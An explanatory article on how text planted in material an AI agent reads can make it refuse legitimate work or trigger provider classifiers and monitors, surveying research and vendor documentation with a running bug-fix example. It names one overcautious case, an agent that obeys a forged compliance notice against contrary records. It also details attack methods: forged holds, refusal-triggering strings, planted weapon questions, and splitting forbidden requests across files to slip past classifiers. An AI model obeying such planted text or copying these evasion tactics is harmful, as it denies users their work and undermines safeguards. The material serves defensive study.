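# How text inserted into an AI agent's session can make it refuse its task

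## How can text from a web page or a tool make an agent stop working?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Tools may open web pages, search mailboxes, run commands or read files, and strangers wrote much of the text they return. The best-known danger is that this text will lead the agent to do something harmful, as when a sentence hidden in a web page gets it to send a password to a thief. A less familiar danger is that the text will make the model abandon a legitimate task, or make a safety system running beside the model cut the task off. When an attacker causes this, it is called a refusal-based denial of service, an attack that uses a service's safeguards to deny the service to its users. An agent can also stop without an attacker, because harmless material sometimes looks dangerous.

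### The agent loop

A language model on its own only continues a text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

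A model's context is the text it reads at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt repeats the previous one word for word and adds the newest material at the end. If the model reads a file at step 5, it reads the file again at step 6 and at every later step, until the context grows too long and the program replaces the context with a shorter version. The model has no separate memory of the file.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug that makes an online shop lose orders, a job that takes 40 steps. By step 22, the agent has read the code, reproduced the bug and changed two files. At step 23, it opens a bug report on the project's public issue tracker, where anyone with an account can post. The report describes a real symptom, followed by a passage that an attacker wrote for the agent. The program adds the report to the context, so from step 24 onwards every request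 to the model contains the attacker's passage as well as the developer's instructions and the finished work.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control commands on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how this trick stopped working once Signaling System 7 gave the commands a separate channel in the 1980s. Programmers can similarly protect a database by passing it a customer's entry in a form that the engine will not execute, whatever the entry contains.

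Language models have no separate channel for instructions, and David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that they will get an equivalent. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and it has no inherent way to rank the recruiter's sentence above the candidate's. OpenAI does not expect a complete solution either, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*.

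The line in the CV is an indirect prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material the agent will read in order to change what the agent does. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user and an outside source that the agent consults. The attack is indirect because the attacker writes to the source and never has to contact the agent. Almost any source can carry the injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other programs.

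Developers try to supply the missing boundary by labelling each piece of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool. The model is supposed to use tool output as information and not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels hold inside the model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, and found that the style of the text outweighed its label. Passages of the model's private reasoning scored 85% on the probe for "own reasoning" when the labels were correct, 83% without any labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words.

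This affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. Those attempts aimed to steal data, but if style can also make a reason for stopping seem authoritative, a forged notice written like one from a compliance department would exploit the same weakness. However, when Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0 to 2% of runs.

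### What kinds of text cause a stop

The simplest kind of text that can make an agent stop is an order to do so. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions, added results from two internet-scanning services and confirmed 15,387 cases. One template, found 1,181 times, orders the AI reader to end with an error. Another, found 326 times, says that an AI system has no permission to use the page. Bare orders like these seldom work. The researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing a sample of all the injections they had found. Across the combinations of model size and page format, the highest rate of following the planted instruction was 8% of runs, for small models reading plain text. Giving a reason can make an order more effective. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao,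 2026) planted false warnings in documents and presented them as an urgent compliance hold. Text can also stop a model without giving a reason or even having a meaning. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes reserved character strings that make Anthropic's Claude models return a refusal whenever the input contains them.

Text on a forbidden subject, such as making a weapon or writing malware, can also stop an agent by triggering a safeguard that reacts to the subject. The text need not address the agent or relate to its task. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists this among the aims of attackers on the web, who can make an AI assistant refuse to process a page by deliberately setting off safety filters.

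Ordinary text that happens to resemble an order or a forbidden subject is also common. Khodayari and colleagues began with 31,206 passages that matched the typical wording of an injection, and about half turned out to be something else, such as a tutorial, a piece of documentation or a news article about injections. Unit 42 reproduces so many malicious prompts in its report that it asks AI agents, in a notice at the top, to treat the page as educational. In the online shop repair, an honest bug report about a login flaw might quote the code that exploits it, and a colleague might have written in good faith that nobody should touch the payment module before Friday.

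An agent cannot disregard every warning that arrives through a tool, because some are true. Xiao's experiments therefore include documents with confidential personal data, where the agent should hold back even though the note pointing this out comes from an unverified source. A forged hold can use the same words as a real one, so the agent has to check records elsewhere to tell them apart.

### Three ways a task stops

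In a model refusal, the model declines or abandons the task in its own output. Xiao gives a typical example, in which an agent with a system prompt telling it to put caution first reviewed a file of software metrics that contained a false compliance notice. The agent noticed that the file's own records listed the document as approved and free of restrictions, but it followed the notice anyway and reported that it had not published or sent anything and would not do so. Similarly, the online shop's agent would stop after step 23, leaving two half-tested files in place. It would close with a polite message to the developer, explaining that a notice forbids changes to the payment code and asking for confirmation. The surrounding program would treat this as an ordinary finished turn, but the developer could read the reason and overrule it.

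In a classifier block, a separate safety system stops the request or the response, whatever the model would have written. Many providers run real-time classifiers, which automatically check inputs or outputs while the model is working. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that files, search results and memory can trigger a block, as well as the user's own words.

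Classifier blocks are easy to confuse with the model's own refusals, partly because both are called refusals. In the response format described in Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, only a classifier block has the stop reason "refusal", and the model's own refusals arrive as plain text. A block also counts technically as a successful response, so a monitoring system that checks only for errors will miss it. The block can occur before any output or partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial output.

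What the developer sees depends on the product. Anthropic's own apps normally show a notice that the request has passed to a fallback model, which is usually less capable. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. A program that calls the model directly has no fallback unless its developers have configured one. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, the turn ends and the session goes idle. The response includes a policy area, such as cybersecurity, and a brief explanation, but it has no field for the passage that caused the block. So a developer who asked about lost orders may learn only that the request could enable cyber harm, and not that the cause was a bug report 23 steps into the record.

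A monitor pauses an agent because of the agent's actions. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a system halts conversations with the company's Astra models if the agent may have misread its instructions in cases such as moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI adds that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is less disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, and if a call is blocked, the agent looks for another approach. The program goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

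Planted text can trigger a monitor through the agent's actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation that lists, as one ground for blocking an action, that it appears to be "driven by hostile content". If the bug report tells the agent to upload the shop's customer list, and the agent tries to at step 24, the monitor steps in. The developer then finds either a paused conversation with a request to review the agent's actions or, after further attempts, a series of approval prompts. The monitor is right to stop the agent because this prevents a theft, but the attacker has still delayed the repair, and the shop is still losing orders. Planned confirmations are different because they don't depend on a suspicion that something has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks before it completes a purchase.

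### Who plants the text, and what they gain

Research on prompt injection has mostly concerned integrity, or whether an agent still does what its user intended. The survey of agent security mentioned above classes indirect prompt injection as an attack on integrity, and cites a case in which text in a project's files led GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to run an attacker's commands. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark also focused on integrity, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks compromised the agent's behaviour, and explicit refusals were rare. Xiao calls attacks that aim to cause refusal the mirror image of this better-known kind. They target availability, or whether the agent works when its user needs it.

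A thief has to get a particular action past an agent's safeguards, but a saboteur only wants the agent to stop, and can use the safeguards to stop it. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) explains the difference by the type of error each attack exploits. A jailbreak, which tricks a model into giving forbidden answers, exploits false negatives, where a safeguard lets harmful text through. Denial of service exploits false positives, where a safeguard flags harmless text or work as harmful. Making a safeguard stricter may well reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

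The attacker needs little access. In Xiao's threat model, the attacker can write only to low-trust places that the agent reads, such as the body of a document, and cannot change the official records against which the agent could check a claim. The author of a hostile bug report has the same limited access. Zhang and colleagues also consider stronger attackers, who tamper with the prompt templates on a user's computer or corrupt the model's training data. Evidence from those attacks does not directly apply to someone who can only file a bug report.

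Site owners plant most of the instructions for AI readers found on the web. In the main part of their data, a public crawl of the web, Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6% of injections to the site's operator, 17.6% to third parties who supply content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% to comments and other user contributions. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. The motives are often defensive. 4,093 injections were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated reuse, while only 13 were meant to extract secrets. An owner who wants to keep scrapers away succeeds if the agent gives up. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the AI reader, though mostly by making it produce nonsense.

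Others have more to gain from stopping an agent. A rival or a vandal can delay a company's work, and a malware author can try to keep an AI analyst from examining a program. Olejnik considers an automated audit in which a model reads a submitted document or code and decides which checks to run. If the submission contains text that stops the model, no checks run and the audit collects no evidence. The record of the stop can look like a normal completion, so the submission may pass as reviewed unless the surrounding program treats the stop as an error.

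## How do real-time classifiers decide to stop a session, and what do they read?

A real-time classifier is often a language model, smaller than the one doing the task. It reads the same text as the main model and scores how likely that text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's system stops the request. Providers withhold many details of these systems to avoid helping attackers, but Anthropic has published two papers on how it builds and tunes one family of them.

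### Checking the prompt and the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system for stopping jailbreaks that extract instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It uses two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic retrained for this job. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, because chat and coding products show users the answer before it is finished. After every token, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

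The system cannot undo a cut-off, even if the rest of the answer would have been harmless. Anthropic trained the output classifier to account for this. Early in training, the classifier's estimate at each token counted separately. Later, the highest estimate so far counted instead, because a single high value is enough to end an answer in real use.

The classifiers learn what to block from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each entry, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them or combine them with known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds a lot of harmless text so that the classifiers also learn what not to block.

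Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code between the user and the model, because a coded answer would get past the output classifier. A text's form, as well as its subject, can therefore make the classifier more likely to block it. An agent that opens a file of scrambled text might trigger the classifier by accident, but this is a guess, because Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions.

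### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold makes a classifier stricter but can cause many false positives. Anthropic's first prototype, whose designers put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is too much for a commercial product. But it resisted attack. Around 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one.

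For the next version, Sharma and colleagues first set three limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single questions and raise the false-positive rate on longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it could raise the rate by at most 5 points.

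In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The range of forbidden subjects also affects the false positive rate, which was about 1.74% on Claude.ai for a version built by the same method but covering all four kinds of weapon.

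### Reading the answer in light of the prompt

Attacks can get past a pair of classifiers when one reads only the input and the other reads only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question across a harmless-looking codebase and had the model put them together, so the question never appeared whole in the input. Other attackers got the model to answer in substitute words, which the output classifier could not recognize as harmful without the prompt.

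The remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone and then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Testers found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt as they did with the older pair of classifiers. But it used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

A cascade reduced the compute required. A first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers the second, the designers can set the first stage's threshold low without stopping more users.

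The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which uses numbers the main model has already computed internally at a given token, so it does not need a separate model. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, then adds the results and a constant. The score is z = W·ψ + b, where ψ is the list of internal numbers, W the weights and b the constant. A standard function then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1.

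A probe that judged every token separately would raise many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and used a similar running average in operation. Suppose one token scores 12 and the other fifteen score −2 each. The first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average of all sixteen is about −1.1, which gives about 25%. A single alarming word in a web page is therefore unlikely to trigger this kind of probe, but several paragraphs of alarming text might.

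If the probe's score passes its threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of requests. They compared four designs:

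| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 0.073% in the first row is lower than the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper because Cunningham and colleagues measured their own later implementation of that design.

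A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the system blocks one request in 2,000, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches every one. At that refusal rate, it would block five requests in 10,000, so four out of five blocks would be mistaken. When harmful requests are rare, most of a classifier's blocks can be mistaken even if it is very accurate overall.

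Agents also send far more requests per task than people do in a chat. If each request in a 40-step job had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 2% of such jobs would be blocked at least once. The chances are not independent, though, because every request repeats the context of the one before. A session with nothing suspicious in it will probably never be blocked, but if there is a suspicious passage, the classifier scores it again at each step. The published rate also comes from running a weapons classifier on general traffic, so it is weak evidence of how often a cybersecurity classifier would block a coding agent. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

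### What Anthropic's deployed classifiers read

Planted text can set off a classifier only if the classifier reads it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the safety checks run on every user request and review everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a mailbox. Content that the user never typed can therefore set them off. Anthropic says the same about its more capable Fable models.

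The scattered-question attack suggests one reason for such a wide scope. A classifier that skipped files would miss a forbidden request hidden in a codebase. But the wide scope also lets the author of a web page or bug report insert text that the classifier will read. Neither help page mentions any allowance for text from a stranger rather than the user.

The same text can have different effects on different models because Anthropic fits the safeguards to each model's abilities. On Opus 5, the cybersecurity classifiers check for requests such as generating exploits or penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences). Anthropic says users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities and fix what they find. On the Fable models, it describes the blocks as intentionally broad and tells users to expect high rates of fallback in cybersecurity, even though the models can help with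 routine tasks. Anthropic also says it is working to reduce mistaken blocks on the Opus models, partly by considering how much it trusts the user's account. A saboteur who tests a passage on one account and model therefore cannot be sure it will work on another.

The policy area in a blocked response is one of five, or is empty if none fits, and Anthropic charges for early blocks in only some of them:

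| Category in the response | What the classifier detected | Charged if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | No |
| bio | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | A request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
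| general_harms | Another area of the usage policy | No |

For every category except reasoning_extraction, Anthropic notes that harmless work can also trigger the classifier. Reasoning_extraction differs because a request to reproduce reasoning need not mention anything dangerous. The wording that causes the block is often in a system prompt or a tool description, for example where a form has a field for the model's thoughts. A developer who connects another company's tool may not have written any of that wording. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so it advises changing the prompt.

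In three categories, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output begins. It does this to disrupt people who test its safeguards on a large scale, and it chose the three categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026. If a block comes after output has begun, the customer pays for the input and the output already sent, whatever the category. In both cases, the account that sent the request pays, even if a stranger wrote the text that caused the block. A block late in a session costs more than one early in the session, because each request contains the whole context. Blocked requests also count towards the customer's request limit, whether or not Anthropic charges for them.

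### A block in the online shop repair

Suppose the hostile bug report contains several paragraphs resembling working attack code instead of an order to the agent. At step 23, the agent's program downloads the report. Nothing unusual happens, because the download is an ordinary tool call and Anthropic's classifiers have not yet received the result.

At step 24, the program sends the context back to the model, now with the report at the end. This example assumes that the cybersecurity classifier works like the ones in the published papers, which concern weapons. If it does, the attack code raises the first score enough to trigger the second stage, which reads the code together with the developer's request to find lost orders. The request is innocent, but the final score still passes the threshold, and the session stops before the model can write that the report is irrelevant.

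The program receives an empty response with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber", and the developer is not charged for it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons and advises developers to check which one they received. However, a sample loop on the same page runs tools while the model requests them and returns anything else as the final response. A program that copied this loop without a check would end the repair at step 24 with an empty answer. The attack code would still be in the context if the developer tried again.

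The block might also come later, if the report scores just under the threshold and the model starts to answer. A diligent agent may then write a test that reproduces the reported attack. Each line makes the answer look more like an exploit, until the score passes the threshold partway through a tool call. The program may already have shown the developer some of this text, because the stop reason arrives only towards the end of a streamed response. The program has to discard the unfinished call, and this time the developer pays for the full input and the lines already written.

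### OpenAI's checks on content

OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety decides where the generated response falls in a list of threats, and blocks the response if the risk is high.

That design may be less likely to stop an agent that has merely read something alarming. In the online shop repair, the bug report would probably send the conversation to the second stage, but the response under review would be a harmless fix to the order system, so it should pass. This is an inference from the description, and OpenAI publishes no figures for such cases. OpenAI also classifies requests. On its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, it advises users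 whose content it has withheld to try again with a narrower scope and only the context they need. This suggests that unnecessary context can contribute to a block.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probe. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check evaluates the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. If an agent is slow, the cause may therefore be a safety check rather than a network fault. OpenAI says that a notice about such a check does not in itself mean the user has broken any rule.

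The consequences can extend beyond one request. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI says it first delays streaming. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If those requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach a safety identifier, a code for one of their users, to each request so that OpenAI can block that user alone. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

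OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar rules for its API models with strong cyber abilities. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests fail with the error code cyber_policy. The withdrawal may affect everyone in an organisation that sends no safety identifiers, but if the organisation sends them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests with the same error code, which can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer.

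Planted text could in principle push a customer towards these thresholds. A company that runs hundreds of agents over hostile web pages might collect many flags without any of its staff asking for anything harmful. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not describe such a case, and the human review before it restricts an individual user should catch some mistakes. OpenAI has also been moving away from penalties on whole accounts. In early 2026, it was sending suspicious coding-agent requests to an older model, and it announced in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases.

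A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Invalid Prompt error despite innocuous conversation logs*, shows how hard it can be for a developer to find the cause of such a block. A company's agent answered questions from other agents by searching the documentation of the company's own web application. OpenAI's system rejected the agent's requests as possible violations of the usage policy, but only after the agent had begun to search. The developer eventually traced the problem to the agent's tools, which imitated common system commands. This single anecdote does not separate the effect of the tools' descriptions from that of the text they returned, but it is consistent with other cases in which something other than the user's typed text triggered the stop.

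### Google's filters

Google documents two layers of protection for its Gemini models. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These apply to all prompts and responses, and developers cannot turn them off. They presumably also cover an agent's tool results, since those become part of its prompt. The second layer consists of adjustable filters for subjects such as harassment and hate speech. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, so they can cause false positives only if a developer turns them on.

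Unlike a block at Anthropic, a block in the interface described there makes the request fail with an ordinary error, so a program that watches only for errors will notice it. The error code "safety" can refer to the input or the response, while three other codes, including one for jailbreaks, always refer to the input, which gives the developer a small clue about where to look. Google's cloud platform has a separate set of codes. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists among them one for unspecified reasons and another for all remaining reasons, and neither gives the developer any clue.

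Developers can also add their own checks. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests calling a second, cheaper Gemini model to evaluate input from a user or a tool. A program could run this check on the bug report before adding it to the context. If the check flagged the report, the program could leave it out and still send the rest of the request.

### Monitoring what the agent does

The systems described so far react to text that the model has read or is writing. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reacts to what the agent does, and halts Astra agents that may have misread their instructions. It reviews the agent's private reasoning and actions, along with the conversation's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company added this monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, and that it requires significant computing.

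The monitor works alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance, so OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can often read the findings and let the agent continue. In some cases, such as on a phone, OpenAI permanently ends the conversation without a detailed explanation. A program that uses the API receives the error code misalignment_policy_violation and has no general way to resume. OpenAI tells developers to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended task instead of automatically retrying the blocked work.

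Whether the monitor can stop an agent depends partly on how the developer connects to the model. In OpenAI's newer Responses API, the monitor can stop a conversation if the program preserves the model's reasoning between calls, keeps a connection open, or uses OpenAI's method of shortening the context. Otherwise, it can raise an alert but cannot link separate requests and stop the conversation. Long-running agents probably use at least one of these three features, since they have to carry their work from step to step. The monitor does not cover the older Chat Completions API.

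Injected text could probably set off this monitor, but that is an inference, because OpenAI describes the behaviour that leads to a stop without saying what might have caused it. The most direct way would be for the bug report described earlier to get the agent to upload the shop's customer list. Astra seldom obeys such text, though. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, its rate of successful defence was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for the previous model. Those tests measured whether attackers could redirect the agent, not whether they could get the monitor to stop it.

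A second route would work even if the agent didn't obey the inserted text. The monitor reads the conversation's inputs and compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions, so a forged note in the bug report saying that the shop's owner has forbidden changes to the payment code might make a proper edit look like a violation. This is even more speculative, and it depends on whether the monitor can tell the owner's words from a stranger's, which is the same problem the agent faces.

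OpenAI expects its safeguards to make mistakes even without an attacker. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says they may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Whether the stop was mistaken or correct, the shop's developer would start with an interrupted repair and a list of actions to review. If the agent had started to upload the customer list, the developer would also have to find out how much of it had been sent.

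## How can inserted text persuade the model itself to decline?

A model can decline a task even when no classifier or monitor intervenes. In the online shop repair, several kinds of passage in the bug report could cause this. The agent might obey a bare order to stop. It might decide that the whole job is unsafe if the passage asks for help with a crime, or that someone has compromised the session if the passage is an obvious hijacking attempt. A false notice of a legal hold might convince it that changing the payment code would do harm.

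These routes need different remedies. An agent that ignores every order in a tool result will ignore an order to stop, but a false notice can still persuade it to stop without containing an order. Many experiments mix the routes, so it is often hard to tell why a model stopped.

### Obeying an order to stop

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a calendar, with text planted in the emails, files and web pages that agents read along the way. The main attack poses as an important message from the user and asks the agent to do something harmful before it returns to its task. An appendix, published in June 2024, also covers texts meant only to make the agent stop. These were a plain request to stop, swearing directed at the agent, instructions to pass a CAPTCHA test or to email somebody something offensive,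 and a warning that what the agent was reading was illegal. Debenedetti and colleagues published the results as a chart without exact rates, and they conclude that the main attack derailed the agent at least as often as any of these texts.

The main attack's results therefore give a rough upper limit on the effect of the stopping texts. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used for most of the additional experiments, solved 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% under the main attack, so the stopping texts probably lowered its success rate by no more than about 19 points. Three simpler hijacking messages had almost no effect, since GPT-4o failed 31 to 33% of the time with them and 31% of the time without an attack. This fits the low compliance that Khodayari and colleagues found when they tested injections from real web pages. But GPT-4o is several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the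 stopping tests on newer models.

### Blocker documents

Orders to stop worked much better on the question-answering systems of the same period. Many of these use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for documents that resemble the user's question and gives the best matches to a model with the question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that adding one "blocker document" to the collection could stop such a system from answering a chosen question. A business might plant one among customer reviews to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

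A blocker has two parts. The first closely resembles the target question so that the search will find it, which happened more than 97% of the time. The second makes the model decline. Shafran and colleagues tried three versions of this second part: a direct order to give a refusal, a passage written by another language model, and a string of text tuned by a program. The program changes the string a little at a time, puts the question to the system after each change, and keeps the changes that bring the answer closer to a refusal. The resulting string is mostly gibberish, with no readable order or warning, so it does not fit any of the routes described above.

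The table shows results for questions about Wikipedia articles, using one of the two search models. Each figure is the share of questions that the system answered before the attack but not after it. The attacker tried to make the system reply either that the documents lacked the information or that answering would be unsafe.

| Model | Tuned text, aiming for "no information" | Order to reply "no information" | Tuned text, aiming for "unsafe" | Order to reply "unsafe" |
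|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61% | 87% | 68% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60% | 87% | 56% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 73% | 73% | 47% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Vicuna-13B | 50% | 86% | 42% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 82% | 45% | 21% |

Five of the six models followed inserted instructions to say "I don't know" more often than instructions to say that answering would be dangerous. One likely reason is that the system's standing instructions already told the model to say "I don't know" when the documents did not contain an answer. Users would also find it hard to notice a false "I don't know", because these systems often give that answer when it is true.

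The tuned texts did not transfer well to larger models. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on eight, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the texts prevented answers to at most 13% of questions. Texts tuned against GPT-4o itself prevented answers to one of ten questions, and those tuned against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to three of ten, but ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. Tuning requires many queries to the target system, so the attacker needs access to it as well as to its documents.

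Shafran and colleagues also compared the models' resistance with their scores on safety benchmarks. Of the three small models they could compare on one benchmark, Llama-2-7B had the highest overall trustworthiness score but was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a model with a strong tendency to refuse would plausibly be easier to push into a refusal.

Several defences worked against the tuned texts. The texts are gibberish, which makes them easy to detect by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their perplexity averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question cut the attack's success rate to 16% or less. Retrieving more documents also helped. For Vicuna-7B, the success rate fell from 72% with three documents to 26% with ten.

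### Judging the whole task unsafe

A later attack used the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) replaced the tuned text with a question on a forbidden subject, such as making a weapon, so that the model would refuse a user's harmless question. With one planted text for each target question, the attack blocked answers to between 65% and 97% of questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents, and to between 25% and 69% of questions from two simpler sets. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the eight models on both simpler sets, with about 25% of its answers blocked, but the attack blocked 79% of its HotpotQA answers.

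Suo and colleagues explain that a model may ignore a forbidden question in a retrieved document and answer the user. They therefore surrounded the forbidden question with text telling the model to treat it as the new question. A model that followed this instruction correctly refused the forbidden question, but it may never have judged whether the user's question was safe.

This could also explain why some defences that worked against blockers failed here. Rewording the user's question raised the attack's success on GPT-3.5 from 95% to 97%. Retrieving more documents also raised it. A tuned blocker depends on the exact question, but a request to make a weapon is just as objectionable whatever the user asks. One planted text could also cover several similar questions if the attacker knew how the search model worked. On HotpotQA, 785 texts stopped GPT-3.5 from answering 92% of 4,232 questions.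 The texts had unusually high perplexity, so a filter could have caught many of them.

An agent in the middle of a long task has more reason to ignore such text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read a planted instruction to change access permissions, finished its task and never mentioned the instruction. The paper offers two explanations for this kind of behaviour. One is principled rejection, in which safety training leads the agent to treat the instruction as illegitimate. The other is incidental bypass, in which the agent passes over the instruction because it is unrelated to the current work. Incidental bypass is possible only after the agent has settled into its task.

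By step 23 of the online shop repair, a paragraph about weapons might therefore have little effect on the agent, while a notice about the payment code would be harder to ignore. This is an inference, and the outputs alone cannot show which explanation is right. Explicit refusals were rare in *INFUSE*, which also suggests that agents do not usually abandon a job just because they encounter an attack. But its attacks were meant to cause harmful actions, so the result may not hold for text designed to provoke a refusal. Some website owners would want an agent to refuse if its own task was harmful.

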